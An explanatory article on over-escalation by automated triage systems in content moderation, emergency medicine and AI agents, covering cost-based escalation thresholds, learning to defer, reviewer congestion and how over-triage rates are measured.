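# Over-escalation by automated triage systems: what unnecessary human review costs and how it is measured

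## What is over-escalation?

Over-escalation happens when an automated triage system sends people cases that, given the information available at the time, were not worth their attention. A triage system is software that sorts incoming cases by urgency or risk and selects the ones a person must see. Researchers and companies have built such systems to rank patients arriving at an emergency department, pick out social media posts for human moderators, and find chatbot conversations in which someone may be planning violence. An AI agent makes the same kind of choice when it decides whether to stop partway through a task and ask its user for approval.

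An escalation occurs when software passes a case to a person or an outside authority. Whoever receives the case is a reviewer, whatever their profession. The opposite of over-escalation is a missed escalation, in which a case that needed a person never reaches one. Software that escalates every case avoids missed escalations, but, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), it doesn't reduce anyone's workload.

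### From arrival to decision

An automated triage system computes a score from the contents of a case, such as a post on a social platform, and compares it with a preset escalation threshold. Depending on which side of the threshold the score falls, the software publishes or removes the post automatically, or queues it for a moderator.

Some scores estimate risk, meaning how likely a post is to be harmful, and others estimate doubt, meaning how likely the software's answer is to be wrong. A post that is plainly a death threat has high risk and almost no doubt, so a system that escalates posts based on risk sends it to a moderator, while a system that escalates based on doubt lets the software remove it without review.

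In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a moderation system in which a large language model first labels a piece of content against a policy. Its options are yes, no, and two "inconclusive" labels, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy. A smaller statistical model then estimates the probability that the label is right, using indicators of the language model's confidence, such as how evenly it spread its probability over the possible answers. The label stands if the estimate reaches a threshold; otherwise, a human moderator decides.

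DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe an AI agent's decision in nearly the same terms. Given a loan application, for instance, the agent predicts whether the human would approve it, estimates its own chance of being right, and then either acts on the prediction or hands the application back. They assume that handing it back, which takes some of the human's labour, is less costly than acting on a wrong prediction. The ratio of those two costs determines the best threshold for acting.

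### The four outcomes

A case has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it needed a person and whether the system escalated it. The table shows how many items fall under each outcome for an imaginary platform that receives 100,000 items, 1,000 of them harmful. For now, we assume that the harmful items are exactly the ones that need a person. The triage system escalates 90% of the harmful items and 5% of the harmless ones.

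| | Needed a person (1,000) | Did not need a person (99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated (5,850) | Correct escalation: 900 | Unneeded escalation: 4,950 |
| Handled automatically (94,150) | Missed escalation: 100 | Correct automatic handling: 94,050 |

Of the 5,850 items reviewers receive, 900 (15.4%) are harmful. That share is the system's precision, called positive predictive value in medical papers. Reviewers examine an average of 6.5 items for each one that needed review.

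The base rate is the share of all incoming cases that need a person, here 1%. The escalation rate is the share of all incoming cases that the system escalates, here 5.85%. The false-escalation rate is the share of the 99,000 cases not needing a person that the system escalated anyway, here 5%. More than five in six reviews on this platform are wasted, although the 5% false-escalation rate is easily misread as meaning that only one in twenty is.

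The words "positive" and "negative" can also be confusing. Someone who thinks of the system as a harm detector will call an unneeded escalation a false positive. Bachar and colleagues count trusting the machine as the positive decision, so they call the same event a false negative and describe it as "unnecessary review cost".

### Why most of the flagged items are harmless

A review queue can be 85% harmless even when the classifier is better at recognising harmless items than harmful ones. This classifier is wrong about 5% of harmless items and 10% of harmful ones, but there are 99 harmless items for every harmful one. In 100,000 items, it therefore makes 4,950 mistakes on harmless items and 100 on harmful ones.

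The arithmetic fits in one line. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a design for workflows in which several AI models cooperate, uses π for the base rate, r for the detection rate (the share of cases needing correction that the system escalates) and f for the false-escalation rate. The reviewer in that design is another model and not a person, but the algebra is the same:

escalation rate = πr + (1 − π)f = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585

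Precision is the first term divided by the sum, 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15.4%. When π is small, the second term is much larger than the first, even if f is also small. Changing only the base rate shows this.

| Base rate | Harmful items escalated | Harmless items escalated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |

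The number of unneeded reviews barely changes across the first three rows, but the number of harmful items that reviewers find does. A better classifier helps, but with detection held at 90% and a base rate of 1%, the false-escalation rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the reviewed items to be harmful.

The base rate also depends on what a team is looking for. Bachar and colleagues look for wrong labels, and in their set of 1,500 multimodal items the language models got roughly 10 to 20% of the labels wrong. At those base rates, the imaginary platform's classifier would have a precision between 67% and 82%. A team that tested it on such a set would see much lower precision when using it to find a harm that occurs in one item out of a hundred.

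Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The system in the example gets 94,950 of 100,000 items right, just under 95%. Software that escalated nothing would get 99% right and miss every harmful item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, warns that accuracy is especially misleading when most actions are benign, because false positives determine whether the human queue stays usable.

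### Unnecessary afterwards, or unjustified at the time

A harmless item in the queue is not always a mistake, although the count so far includes every one as a mistake. Suppose a triage system sends a man with chest pain to the emergency department, where doctors find a strained muscle. He did not need emergency care, but the system may still have been right to send him.

Chest pain brings more than 6.5 million people a year to US emergency departments, according to *Biobehavioral approach to distinguishing panic symptoms from medical illness*. AHA (2021), a pocket guideline from the American Heart Association, reports that only 5.1% have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency). If only those cases count, sending people with chest pain to hospital has a third of the precision of the imaginary platform's queue. Hardly anyone would call it over-escalation,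 because a strained muscle and a heart attack can look the same from the outside, and missing a heart attack can kill. The 5.1% also excludes other serious causes of chest pain.

In 2017 the American insurer Anthem began to review, and sometimes refuse to pay for, emergency visits whose final diagnosis appeared on its list of nonemergent conditions. Chou, Gondi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of a Commercial Insurance Policy to Deny Coverage*, applied the list to a national sample of visits by privately insured patients aged 15 to 64. The policy would have put 15.7% of the visits at risk of denial. But 87.9% of all visits in the sample had the same presenting symptoms as those visits, and 65.1% of this larger group received emergency-level care, meaning that staff triaged the patient as urgent, ran at least two diagnostic tests, or admitted or transferred the patient. Hospitals admitted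 or transferred 26.5% of the patients with chest pain. Even among the 69 chest-pain visits that the policy could have denied, about three quarters had received emergency-level care. That is a small number of visits, and running tests is only a rough sign that the patient needed them, but patients at home could hardly have been more certain about their condition than the staff who examined them.

The urgency of an emergency visit is often clearer at discharge than on arrival. *Concordance in Medical Urgency Classification of Discharge Diagnoses and Reasons for Visit* used US data from 2018 and 2019 to sort emergency visits into urgency categories, both by discharge diagnosis and by the reason the patient gave on arrival. Its method could place 53.9% of visits in a single category with high probability using the diagnosis, but only 12.4% using the patient's reason. Even a discharge diagnosis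 may not explain the symptoms. *Do Emergency Department Patients Receive a Pathological Diagnosis?* found that in 2009 only 52% of chest-pain patients left the emergency department with a diagnosis that explained the pain.

US law judges whether a case is an emergency by what the patient could know. Under *Preventing surprise medical bills for emergency services* (2023), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the test is whether a "prudent layperson" with average medical knowledge could reasonably expect serious harm without immediate attention. For plan years from January 2022, the section bars insurers from defining emergencies solely by diagnosis codes. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, likewise tells payers in its guidance to consider the presenting symptoms, not the final diagnosis. *What is EMTALA?*, from the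 American College of Emergency Physicians, reproduces the passage.

In the strict sense, a system over-escalates when it escalates a case even though the information available at the time does not justify it. If an escalation was justified on that information but later proved unnecessary, the cause was uncertainty about the future, not a fault in the system. To tell the two apart, one can ask a competent person who has only the same information whether the escalation was justified.

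In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience assigned an urgency category to each of 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. They used the notes made on arrival, without seeing later tests, diagnoses or treatment, and a third senior nurse settled disagreements. Their categories served as the reference standard for judging whether a system's escalations were right or wrong. A language model working from the notes alone over-triaged 68 patients (28.8%), meaning it put them in a more urgent category than the nurses did. When the same model could also look up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases, it over-triaged 30 (12.7%). Neither version had access to the patients' outcomes, so bad luck cannot explain the gap, and much of the plain model's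 over-triage was avoidable at the time.

Wong and Wong also graded patients by what happened to them afterwards, and the number of errors varied widely with the standard used. The plain model put 86 patients in the most urgent band. The nurses, judging from the arrival notes, agreed about 46 of them, which leaves 40 errors. Of the same 86, 82 went on to need at least substantial acute treatment or a hospital bed, which leaves 4 errors. Only 13 showed signs of life-threatening illness, so by that stricter outcome there were 73 errors. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, and Wong and Wong note that emergency medicine has no universally accepted gold standard for how urgent a patient was.

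Judging an escalation by the information available at the time can excuse too much, because almost any escalation will look prudent to somebody. The federal rule uses an ordinary person's judgment and Wong and Wong used senior nurses' judgment, and a case that passes the first test may well fail the second. It seems fair to hold software with access to guidelines and past cases to a standard closer to the nurses'.

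Missed escalations raise the same problem. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees examined the messages, and some wanted to tell the police. The company's leaders decided against it because the messages did not meet their standard of "a credible and imminent risk". Months later, in February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes a Texas teenager whom the company also chose not to report, after he role-played shooting his teachers and classmates and uploaded a map of his school. Employees know of no violence by him since. If not reporting the first user was a mistake, not reporting the second probably was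 too, whether or not violence followed.

The 4,950 harmless items on the imaginary platform are therefore an upper limit on its over-escalation. Some of them will have looked threatening enough that any sensible moderator would have wanted to review them.

### Where the case goes, and who pays

An escalated case can go to a reviewer inside the organisation, to an outside authority, or back to the user with advice to seek professional help. OpenAI uses all three. According to Mint's *Think twice before typing!*, conversations that suggest a threat to others go to trained moderators, who may alert the police if they see an imminent danger. OpenAI directs users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, and does not refer their cases to the police.

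When the reviewer works for the organisation, the organisation bears the cost, which Bachar and colleagues calculate as the review time multiplied by the reviewer's hourly wage. Unnecessary reviews can also make other people in the queue wait longer. At Wong and Wong's hospital, urgent patients typically waited about 32 minutes and nonurgent ones about 240, so a patient given too high a priority is seen early and delays somebody else. With an AI agent, the reviewer is often the user, who is interrupted by each review.

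When a company reports someone to the police, most of the burden falls on people outside the company. The public pays for the officers' time, and the person flagged suffers fear and a loss of privacy. OpenAI has cited the distress to a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced. Mint reports that the company used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it has since announced more than 200 in a single quarter without giving a baseline. People outside the company can't tell from that number how many of the referrals were needed.

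Advice to see a professional costs the organisation almost nothing, since none of its staff has to look at the case. The user worries and pays for the journey and the appointment, and a clinician spends time on the visit. Under a policy like the one Chou and colleagues studied, the man with the strained muscle might follow the software's advice, learn that his heart was fine, and then find that his insurer would not cover the visit.

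## When is sending a case to a person worth its cost?

Every review costs something, while a machine's decision does harm only if it is wrong. The basic rule for escalation weighs the certain cost against the possible one. Let c_l be the cost of a review, c_w the cost of an error, and p the probability that the software's own decision on a case is wrong. If the software decides alone, the expected cost is p × c_w. If it hands the case to a reviewer who gets it right, the cost is c_l. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

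p × c_w > c_l, that is, when p > c_l / c_w

If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the software should escalate every case on which it has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If an error costs as much as four reviews, the threshold is 25%, and if it costs no more than one review, escalation never lowers the expected cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that these thresholds give the lowest expected cost, provided the software estimates its own accuracy correctly.

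Under this rule, a case is worth a person's attention if its chance of error is above the threshold. If the threshold is 2%, a case with a 3% chance of error is worth reviewing, even though 97 in 100 such reviews will change nothing. Sending a case with a 1% chance is over-escalation, even if the reviewer happens to find a mistake.

### Chow's reading machine

The rule goes back to machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, dealt with characters distorted by worn printing and equipment noise. The machine could name a character or reject it, giving no answer. Chow put weights on errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected risk. In Highleyman's (1962) simple version, every error carries the same penalty, every rejection carries a smaller one, and a correct reading carries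 none. The escalation rule is the same, with human review in place of rejection. Researchers still use the term "reject option" for the choice not to answer.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the share of cases a system rejects to the share it gets wrong. A system that rejects its most doubtful cases first avoids many errors with its first rejections and fewer with each further one. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that, under the optimal rule, the rate at which errors fall as rejections rise equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 2%, the system would have gotten about two of the last hundred rejected cases wrong.

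When there are only two possible answers, the cases to reject are those where the probability of yes falls in a middle range. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) defines that range using a rejection cost c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise rejects the case. With c at 2%, a moderation system would publish posts with less than a 2% chance of being harmful, remove those above 98%, and send the rest to a moderator. If wrongly removing a post costs only as much as 10 reviews, while wrongly publishing one costs as much as 50, the threshold for removal drops to 90% and the threshold for publishing stays at 2%.

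### What the next harmful item costs

Suppose the imaginary platform publishes everything it does not escalate, so its only possible error is missing a harmful item. At its present threshold, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful items by sending 5,850 items to reviewers. A lower threshold would flag 97% of the harmful items and 20% of the harmless ones, sending reviewers 970 + 19,800 = 20,770 items.

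The change would add 14,920 reviews and find 70 more harmful items, or about 213 reviews for each one. It is worth making only if missing a harmful item costs more than 213 reviews. Across the whole queue, the average would rise from 6.5 to about 21 reviews per harmful item. That average understates the reviews needed for each additional find because it includes the 900 harmful items already in the queue.

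The next table compares the two thresholds with the extremes of reviewing nothing and reviewing everything. All the costs are in reviews.

| Policy | Reviews | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 | Total cost if a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Present threshold | 5,850 | 100 | 10,850 | 55,850 | 505,850 |
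| Lower threshold | 20,770 | 30 | 22,270 | 35,770 | 170,770 |
| Escalate everything | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The figure of 213 is an average over all the items between the old threshold and the new one. If the scores are informative, items just below the old threshold are more likely to be harmful than those just above the new one. Lowering the threshold only part of the way might therefore be worthwhile even if lowering it all the way is not.

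People who want more review sometimes argue that the software should send everything to a person because a miss is so much worse than a wasted review. If a missed item can lead to a death, counting a miss as 50 or 500 times as bad as a wasted review does seem far too low, and the arithmetic in the last column of the table does not by itself rule out full review. Going from the lower threshold to full review takes another 79,230 reviews and finds the last 30 harmful items, which is 2,641 reviews per item. At a minute per review, that is about 44 hours of work for each item, and most people would spend a week of a moderator's time to prevent a death.

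Few harmful items on a platform threaten anyone's life, though. An insult or a scam needs a different ratio from a credible threat to kill, and software that can tell them apart can use a different threshold for each. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, and the cost of an error can vary too. The cost of a miss can't be unlimited, however. If it were, every item that one reviewer passed would have to go to a second, then a third. Nobody staffs a queue that way, because those reviewers could find more harm by looking at other items.

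### When the reviewers are busy

When a team has a fixed number of hours, each extra review leaves another undone. Suppose the platform's moderators have time for 5,850 reviews and the software starts sending them 20,770 items. If they review items in order of arrival, they examine 28% of the queue and find about 273 harmful items, down from 900. The change was meant to catch 70 more harmful items, but it lets 627 more through. The moderators could get back to 900 by reviewing the highest-scoring items first, but they would then be reviewing the same items as under the old threshold.

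Chow's 1957 paper has a version of the rule that suits a team with limited review hours. It minimises errors for a given rejection rate instead of minimising cost. In a review queue, the software would rank cases by the expected cost of leaving them to the machine and escalate the highest first until the hours run out. The threshold is the expected cost of the last case escalated, so it rises when more high-risk cases arrive.

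Delays begin well before a team reaches full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The team reviews them one at a time, taking a random amount of time for each, and can clear μ per hour on average. The mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then 1/(μ − λ) hours. The table applies this formula to a team that can clear 100 cases an hour.

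| Arrivals per hour | Mean time per case | Cases waiting or under review | Total time each further case adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 | 15 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 | 4 hours |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 | 100 hours |

The third column follows from Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to human review. Under this law, the mean time a case takes equals the backlog divided by the throughput. The last column shows how much total time each extra case adds across all cases when arrivals rise slightly, calculated as μ/(μ − λ)². At 99 arrivals an hour, an extra case spends an hour in the system and adds 99 hours to the other cases' combined time.

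The cost of a review should therefore include congestion. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) gives each escalation a fixed labour cost plus a congestion cost that rises with the length of the queue. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a person checks an AI draft only if its risk of error exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on how long the check keeps other tasks waiting. Suppose that each hour a case spends in the system costs a tenth as much as a review, and that a miss costs as much as 50 reviews. Congestion then raises the escalation threshold from 2% to 2.05% at 80 arrivals an hour, to 2.8% at 95, and to 22% at 99.

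The formula no longer works at 100 arrivals an hour, because the backlog grows without limit. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that, to prevent this, the software must escalate fewer cases per hour than the whole team of reviewers can clear. If the team is too small, the paper's design allows a higher error rate so that fewer cases need a person. *Flow-by-Flow* instead proposes controlling what enters the queue by attaching a cost to submissions that need review. The institution can raise that cost, like a congestion charge, until the load fits its capacity.

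An operator can also hire more reviewers. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) considers the escalation threshold and team size together. A higher threshold means more missed cases and fewer reviewers to pay, but its effect on queueing costs is harder to predict.

Cost models of this sort can leave out one benefit of review. Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that moderators' verdicts help train the classifier. Congestion in the review queue delays those verdicts, and the classifier receives them only for posts that the system sends to review. An occasional review of a low-risk post may therefore be worth more than the basic rule implies, because it shows the operator what the software has been letting through.

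### When the reviewer can be wrong

So far this section has assumed that the reviewer is always right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption. Its method, learning to defer, takes into account how well the person would do on the same case. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical program that looks for melanoma and is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind. If the program defers based only on its own uncertainty, it will send such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues prove that the older reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the reviewer's expected loss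 is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for a system in which only mistakes count: defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Under that rule a person gets even the cases on which the two are equally good, since the reviewer's time is free. Their framework also allows a charge for each consultation. With q for the reviewer's probability of error, the software should then escalate when

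p × c_w > c_l + q × c_w, that is, when p − q > c_l / c_w

The decision now depends on how much the reviewer improves on the machine. Suppose the machine has a 6% chance of error on a case, and an error again costs as much as 50 reviews, so the rule requires review to lower the chance of error by two percentage points. A reviewer who errs on 1% of such cases lowers it by five points, which justifies the review. If the reviewer errs on 5%, the gain is only one point and the review isn't worth the time, although the basic rule would have sent the case to a person.

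Researchers disagree about whether to train the classifier together with the part that decides when to defer. Mozannar and Sontag train them together, and illustrate why with an example in which the reviewer is always right on the larger of two groups of cases and the classifier is too simple to handle both. If the classifier is trained alone, it fits both groups badly. Joint training lets it learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the reviewer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that a jointly trained classifier does worst on the cases it normally passes to reviewers. If reviewers are off sick or on holiday, the classifier has to decide those cases anyway, which is a serious problem for a team that works in shifts.

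Neither form of the rule limits how much work a reviewer gets. If one analyst is better than the software and all her colleagues on every case, she receives every case. Alves and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of cases for each reviewer in each batch, such as a day's work, because a workload that is manageable on average over a month can still be too much in one day. One model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, and an optimisation program then assigns the whole batch at once. They tested this with a dataset of a million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, and teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. The cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average. The simulated analysts made errors according to a formula, so it is unclear how much a human team would save.

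Newer methods adjust the deferral rule during a shift to account for reviewers who make more mistakes as they tire. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), the software counts the cases a reviewer has already handled and is trained to keep that total between a lower and an upper limit. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the software uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, and handles more cases itself when the reviewer's accuracy drops.

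On a hate-speech dataset with a simulated reviewer who got steadily worse, the method of Mou and colleagues brought the combined accuracy of person and machine to 92.05%, compared with 90.7% for a system that did not account for change over time. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled small photographs, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The smallest gain could be chance, since each person had given only 200 answers. Mou and colleagues say that the method still needs validation with real clinicians and moderators before any high-stakes use. The software also estimates a reviewer's performance only from the cases it sends, so if it sends very few, it may not detect that the reviewer has recovered.

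### Who sets the ratio

All these rules depend on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, which is seldom available in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates are faulty, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

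Small biases in software's estimates of its own accuracy matter most when errors are expensive. If one error costs as much as 50 reviews, the software should act alone only when it has at least a 98% chance of being right. If its estimates are two percentage points too low, it will escalate every case it isn't certain to get right. If they are two points too high, it will act with a 96% chance of being right, which doubles the acceptable risk of error from 2% to 4%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction, and the language models they tested were often off by far more than two points.

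The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that all that matters is which side of the threshold a probability falls on. With c at 20%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. But for a rare and serious harm, the threshold falls where there is little evidence to check the probabilities against. Of 1,000 items with a true risk of 0.5%, about five are harmful, so a team would have to label thousands of items, nearly all harmless, to check whether a score of 0.5% is right.

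The costs are harder still to establish, and are usually unknown in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). Alves and colleagues derived a cost ratio from a performance target. The usual aim with their dataset is to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting 5% of honest applicants, and from this they calculated that accepting one fraudulent application is about as bad as rejecting 17.5 honest ones. A different target would give a different ratio, even if the cost of each mistake to the bank and the applicants stayed the same. They also ran their tests with the ratio five times higher and five times lower, which is a sensible precaution with any ratio of this kind.

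Every threshold implies something about the cost of a miss relative to a review, even if nobody has considered it. A platform that turns down the 14,920 extra reviews is acting as if a miss costs less than 213 reviews. Engineers often set the threshold by trial and error. Bouchard, in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, describes this as the usual practice in model cascades, where a cheap language model passes the questions it is unsure about to an expensive one.

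The organisation that runs the triage system usually chooses the threshold, but it rarely bears the losses from both missed cases and unnecessary escalations. A platform pays its moderators, while the victim bears most of the harm from a missed threat. If the platform counts only its own money, it will set c_w too low and escalate too little. Outsiders bear most of the burden of reports to the police, so the same accounting leads to too many of them. Suppose the harm from a missed threat is equivalent to the cost of 5,000 moderator reviews. A company that counts only the cost of one review per report would report anyone whose risk exceeds 0.02%. If the police visit burdens the officers and the family by the equivalent of 500 reviews, the threshold should be about 10%.

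Measurement can't settle how many families it is acceptable to frighten to prevent one attack. People who agree on every probability may still disagree about this, and the engineers who set the threshold have no special authority to decide it. A company can at least publish the ratio it uses so that the people affected can dispute it.

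## How is over-escalation measured?

Nearly every measure of over-escalation is calculated from the counts of four possible outcomes. TP is the number of correct escalations, FP the number of unneeded ones, FN the number of missed ones, and TN the number of cases the software correctly handled alone. N is the total number of cases. The table gives six measures for the imaginary platform at its current threshold, at the lower threshold that catches 70 more harmful items, and with every item escalated. It assumes each review takes three minutes.

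| Measure | Formula | Present threshold | Lower threshold | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Escalation rate | (TP + FP) / N | 5.85% | 20.77% | 100% |
| False-escalation rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.4% | 4.7% | 1% |
| Number needed to evaluate | (TP + FP) / TP | 6.5 | 21.4 | 100 |
| Reviewer hours | (TP + FP) × 3 / 60 | 292.5 | 1,038.5 | 5,000 |

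Lowering the threshold would add 746 hours of work for the moderators, and more than 95% of the items in their queue would be harmless. A team that reported only the detection rate could still call the change an improvement, and the false-escalation rate of 20% may sound tolerable.

The escalation rate is the easiest measure to obtain because nobody has to decide which cases were harmful. For the same reason, it can't show whether the escalations were needed. A rate of 5.85% is high if 1% of items are harmful and far too low if 10% are.

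Real systems diverge just as much. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, an AI agent that reviews blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that chronically ill patients take at home. Their employer, AnsibleHealth, developed Sentinel and paid for the study. Sentinel looks up the patient's records and assigns each reading one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue. They compared it with fixed cut-offs and with a statistical rule that flags departures from the patient's previous 30 days of readings. In the next table, an escalation is an emergency or urgent rating, and a reading needed one if at least two of the three clinicians who graded it said so.

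| Measure | Sentinel | Fixed cut-offs | Statistical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 88.5% | 98.1% | 18.3% |
| False-escalation rate | 14.3% | 40.8% | 6.1% |
| Precision | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The statistical rule had the lowest false-escalation rate and better precision than the fixed cut-offs, but it missed 85 of the 104 readings that needed action. Many of the patients had constantly abnormal values, which the rule treated as normal for them.

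### Three denominators for one over-triage rate

Medical papers often summarise over-escalation as an "over-triage rate", which is the number of over-triaged patients divided by a total that varies between papers. In some papers the total is all patients, in others it is the patients who did not need the higher level of care, and in others it is the patients who received it.

The choice can change the result severalfold. *Clinical Implications of Over- and Under-Triage Using Need for Trauma Intervention* (2024) analysed 1,030,526 injured patients in a US database. By the standard method, hospitals called out the full trauma team for 108,823 patients without major trauma. The table shows that number in all three ways, next to the unneeded escalations of Sentinel and the imaginary platform.

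| Over-triaged cases as a share of | US trauma patients | Sentinel | Imaginary platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10.6% | 11.1% | 4.95% |
| Cases that did not need escalation | 13% | 14.3% | 5% |
| Escalated cases | 61% | 36.1% | 84.6% |

The platform has the lowest rate in the first two rows and the highest in the third.

Trauma hospitals generally use the third row. Their standard tool is the Cribari matrix, a two-by-two table that classifies patients by whether their trauma was major or minor and whether they got a full trauma team. Its over-triage rate is FP / (TP + FP), or 1 minus precision. Medical Algorithms' *Cribari matrix for accuracy of triage assessment* calls this the "false positive rate", a term statisticians normally use for FP / (FP + TN). For the platform, the first formula would give 84.6% and the second 5%.

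Dividing by the number of patients escalated is practical because it leaves out the thousands of hospital patients with minor injuries whom nobody would consider for a trauma team. Two Norwegian studies, *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* and *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, note that this group is hard to count and would strongly bias a rate that included it.

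The share of harmless cases that a system escalates depends strongly on how many easy cases are counted. *Calculating trauma triage precision* (Lossius, Rehn and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,384 patients from five years of Stavanger University Hospital's trauma registry. By a common definition, 914 of them did not have major trauma, and a trauma team met about 728 of those, or 80%. But the registry leaves out most minor injuries. The hospital treated about 3,400 of these a year, or 17,000 over the period, and counting them all lowers the rate to about 4%. Among the patients a team met, 67% did not have major trauma, whether or not the minor injuries are counted. A platform could lower its reported false-escalation rate in the same way. If its classifier wrongly escalated 5% of 100,000 harmless items, running it on another 900,000 that were obviously harmless would cut the rate to 0.5%, but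 moderators would still have the same number of reviews to do.

Under-triage has the same problem. The Cribari matrix divides the missed patients by everyone who did not get the full team, while Lossius and colleagues divide them by everyone with major trauma. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, a Swedish study, the same 47 missed patients give an under-triage rate of 11.2% by the matrix and 28.8% as a share of the severely injured. Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) gives a third calculation, which counts patients who met a hospital's own criteria for calling the team but did not get one. This measures whether staff followed the protocol, so a hospital with poor criteria could score perfectly. In *Trauma Undertriage and Overtriage Rates* (2016), Peng and Xiang ask whether the field is using the wrong formulas.

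The numerator varies too. Sentinel's published over-triage rate is 22.5% because Kim and colleagues count all 105 readings that it placed at least one level too high, including those it marked for review within two weeks when the clinicians saw no issue. Sentinel rated only 52 readings urgent or emergency when the clinicians did not. According to Lossius and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons associates most trauma systems with over-triage of 30–50%. The comparable figure for Sentinel is 36.1%, not the published 22.5%. Readers can make such conversions only if a paper reports all four counts, and many papers give just a percentage.

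### Net benefit

None of these measures can say whether 70 more finds are worth 14,850 more unneeded reviews. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method for that kind of question, because the usual accuracy measures for medical prediction models do not address clinical consequences. It combines benefits and harms into a single number, the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

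Here p is the risk at which a decision maker would be indifferent between acting and not acting. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that setting p at 5% implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. At 2%, the ratio is 49. This agrees with the rule that a 2% threshold is right when a miss is as bad as 50 reviews, since finding a harmful item avoids the equivalent of 50 reviews but takes one review, a net gain of 49.

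At p = 2%, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 0.0204, and the platform's options compare as follows:

- present threshold: 0.0090 − 0.0495 × 0.0204 = 0.0080
- lower threshold: 0.0097 − 0.1980 × 0.0204 = 0.0057
- escalate everything: 0.0100 − 0.9900 × 0.0204 = −0.0102
- escalate nothing: 0

The present threshold's net benefit of 0.0080 is equivalent to finding 800 harmful items in 100,000 with no unneeded reviews. The lower threshold's net benefit is equivalent to finding about 570. Both counts in the formula must be divided by N, the total number of cases. Using the detection rate and the false-escalation rate instead gives 0.899 for the present threshold and 0.966 for the lower one, which reverses the ranking.

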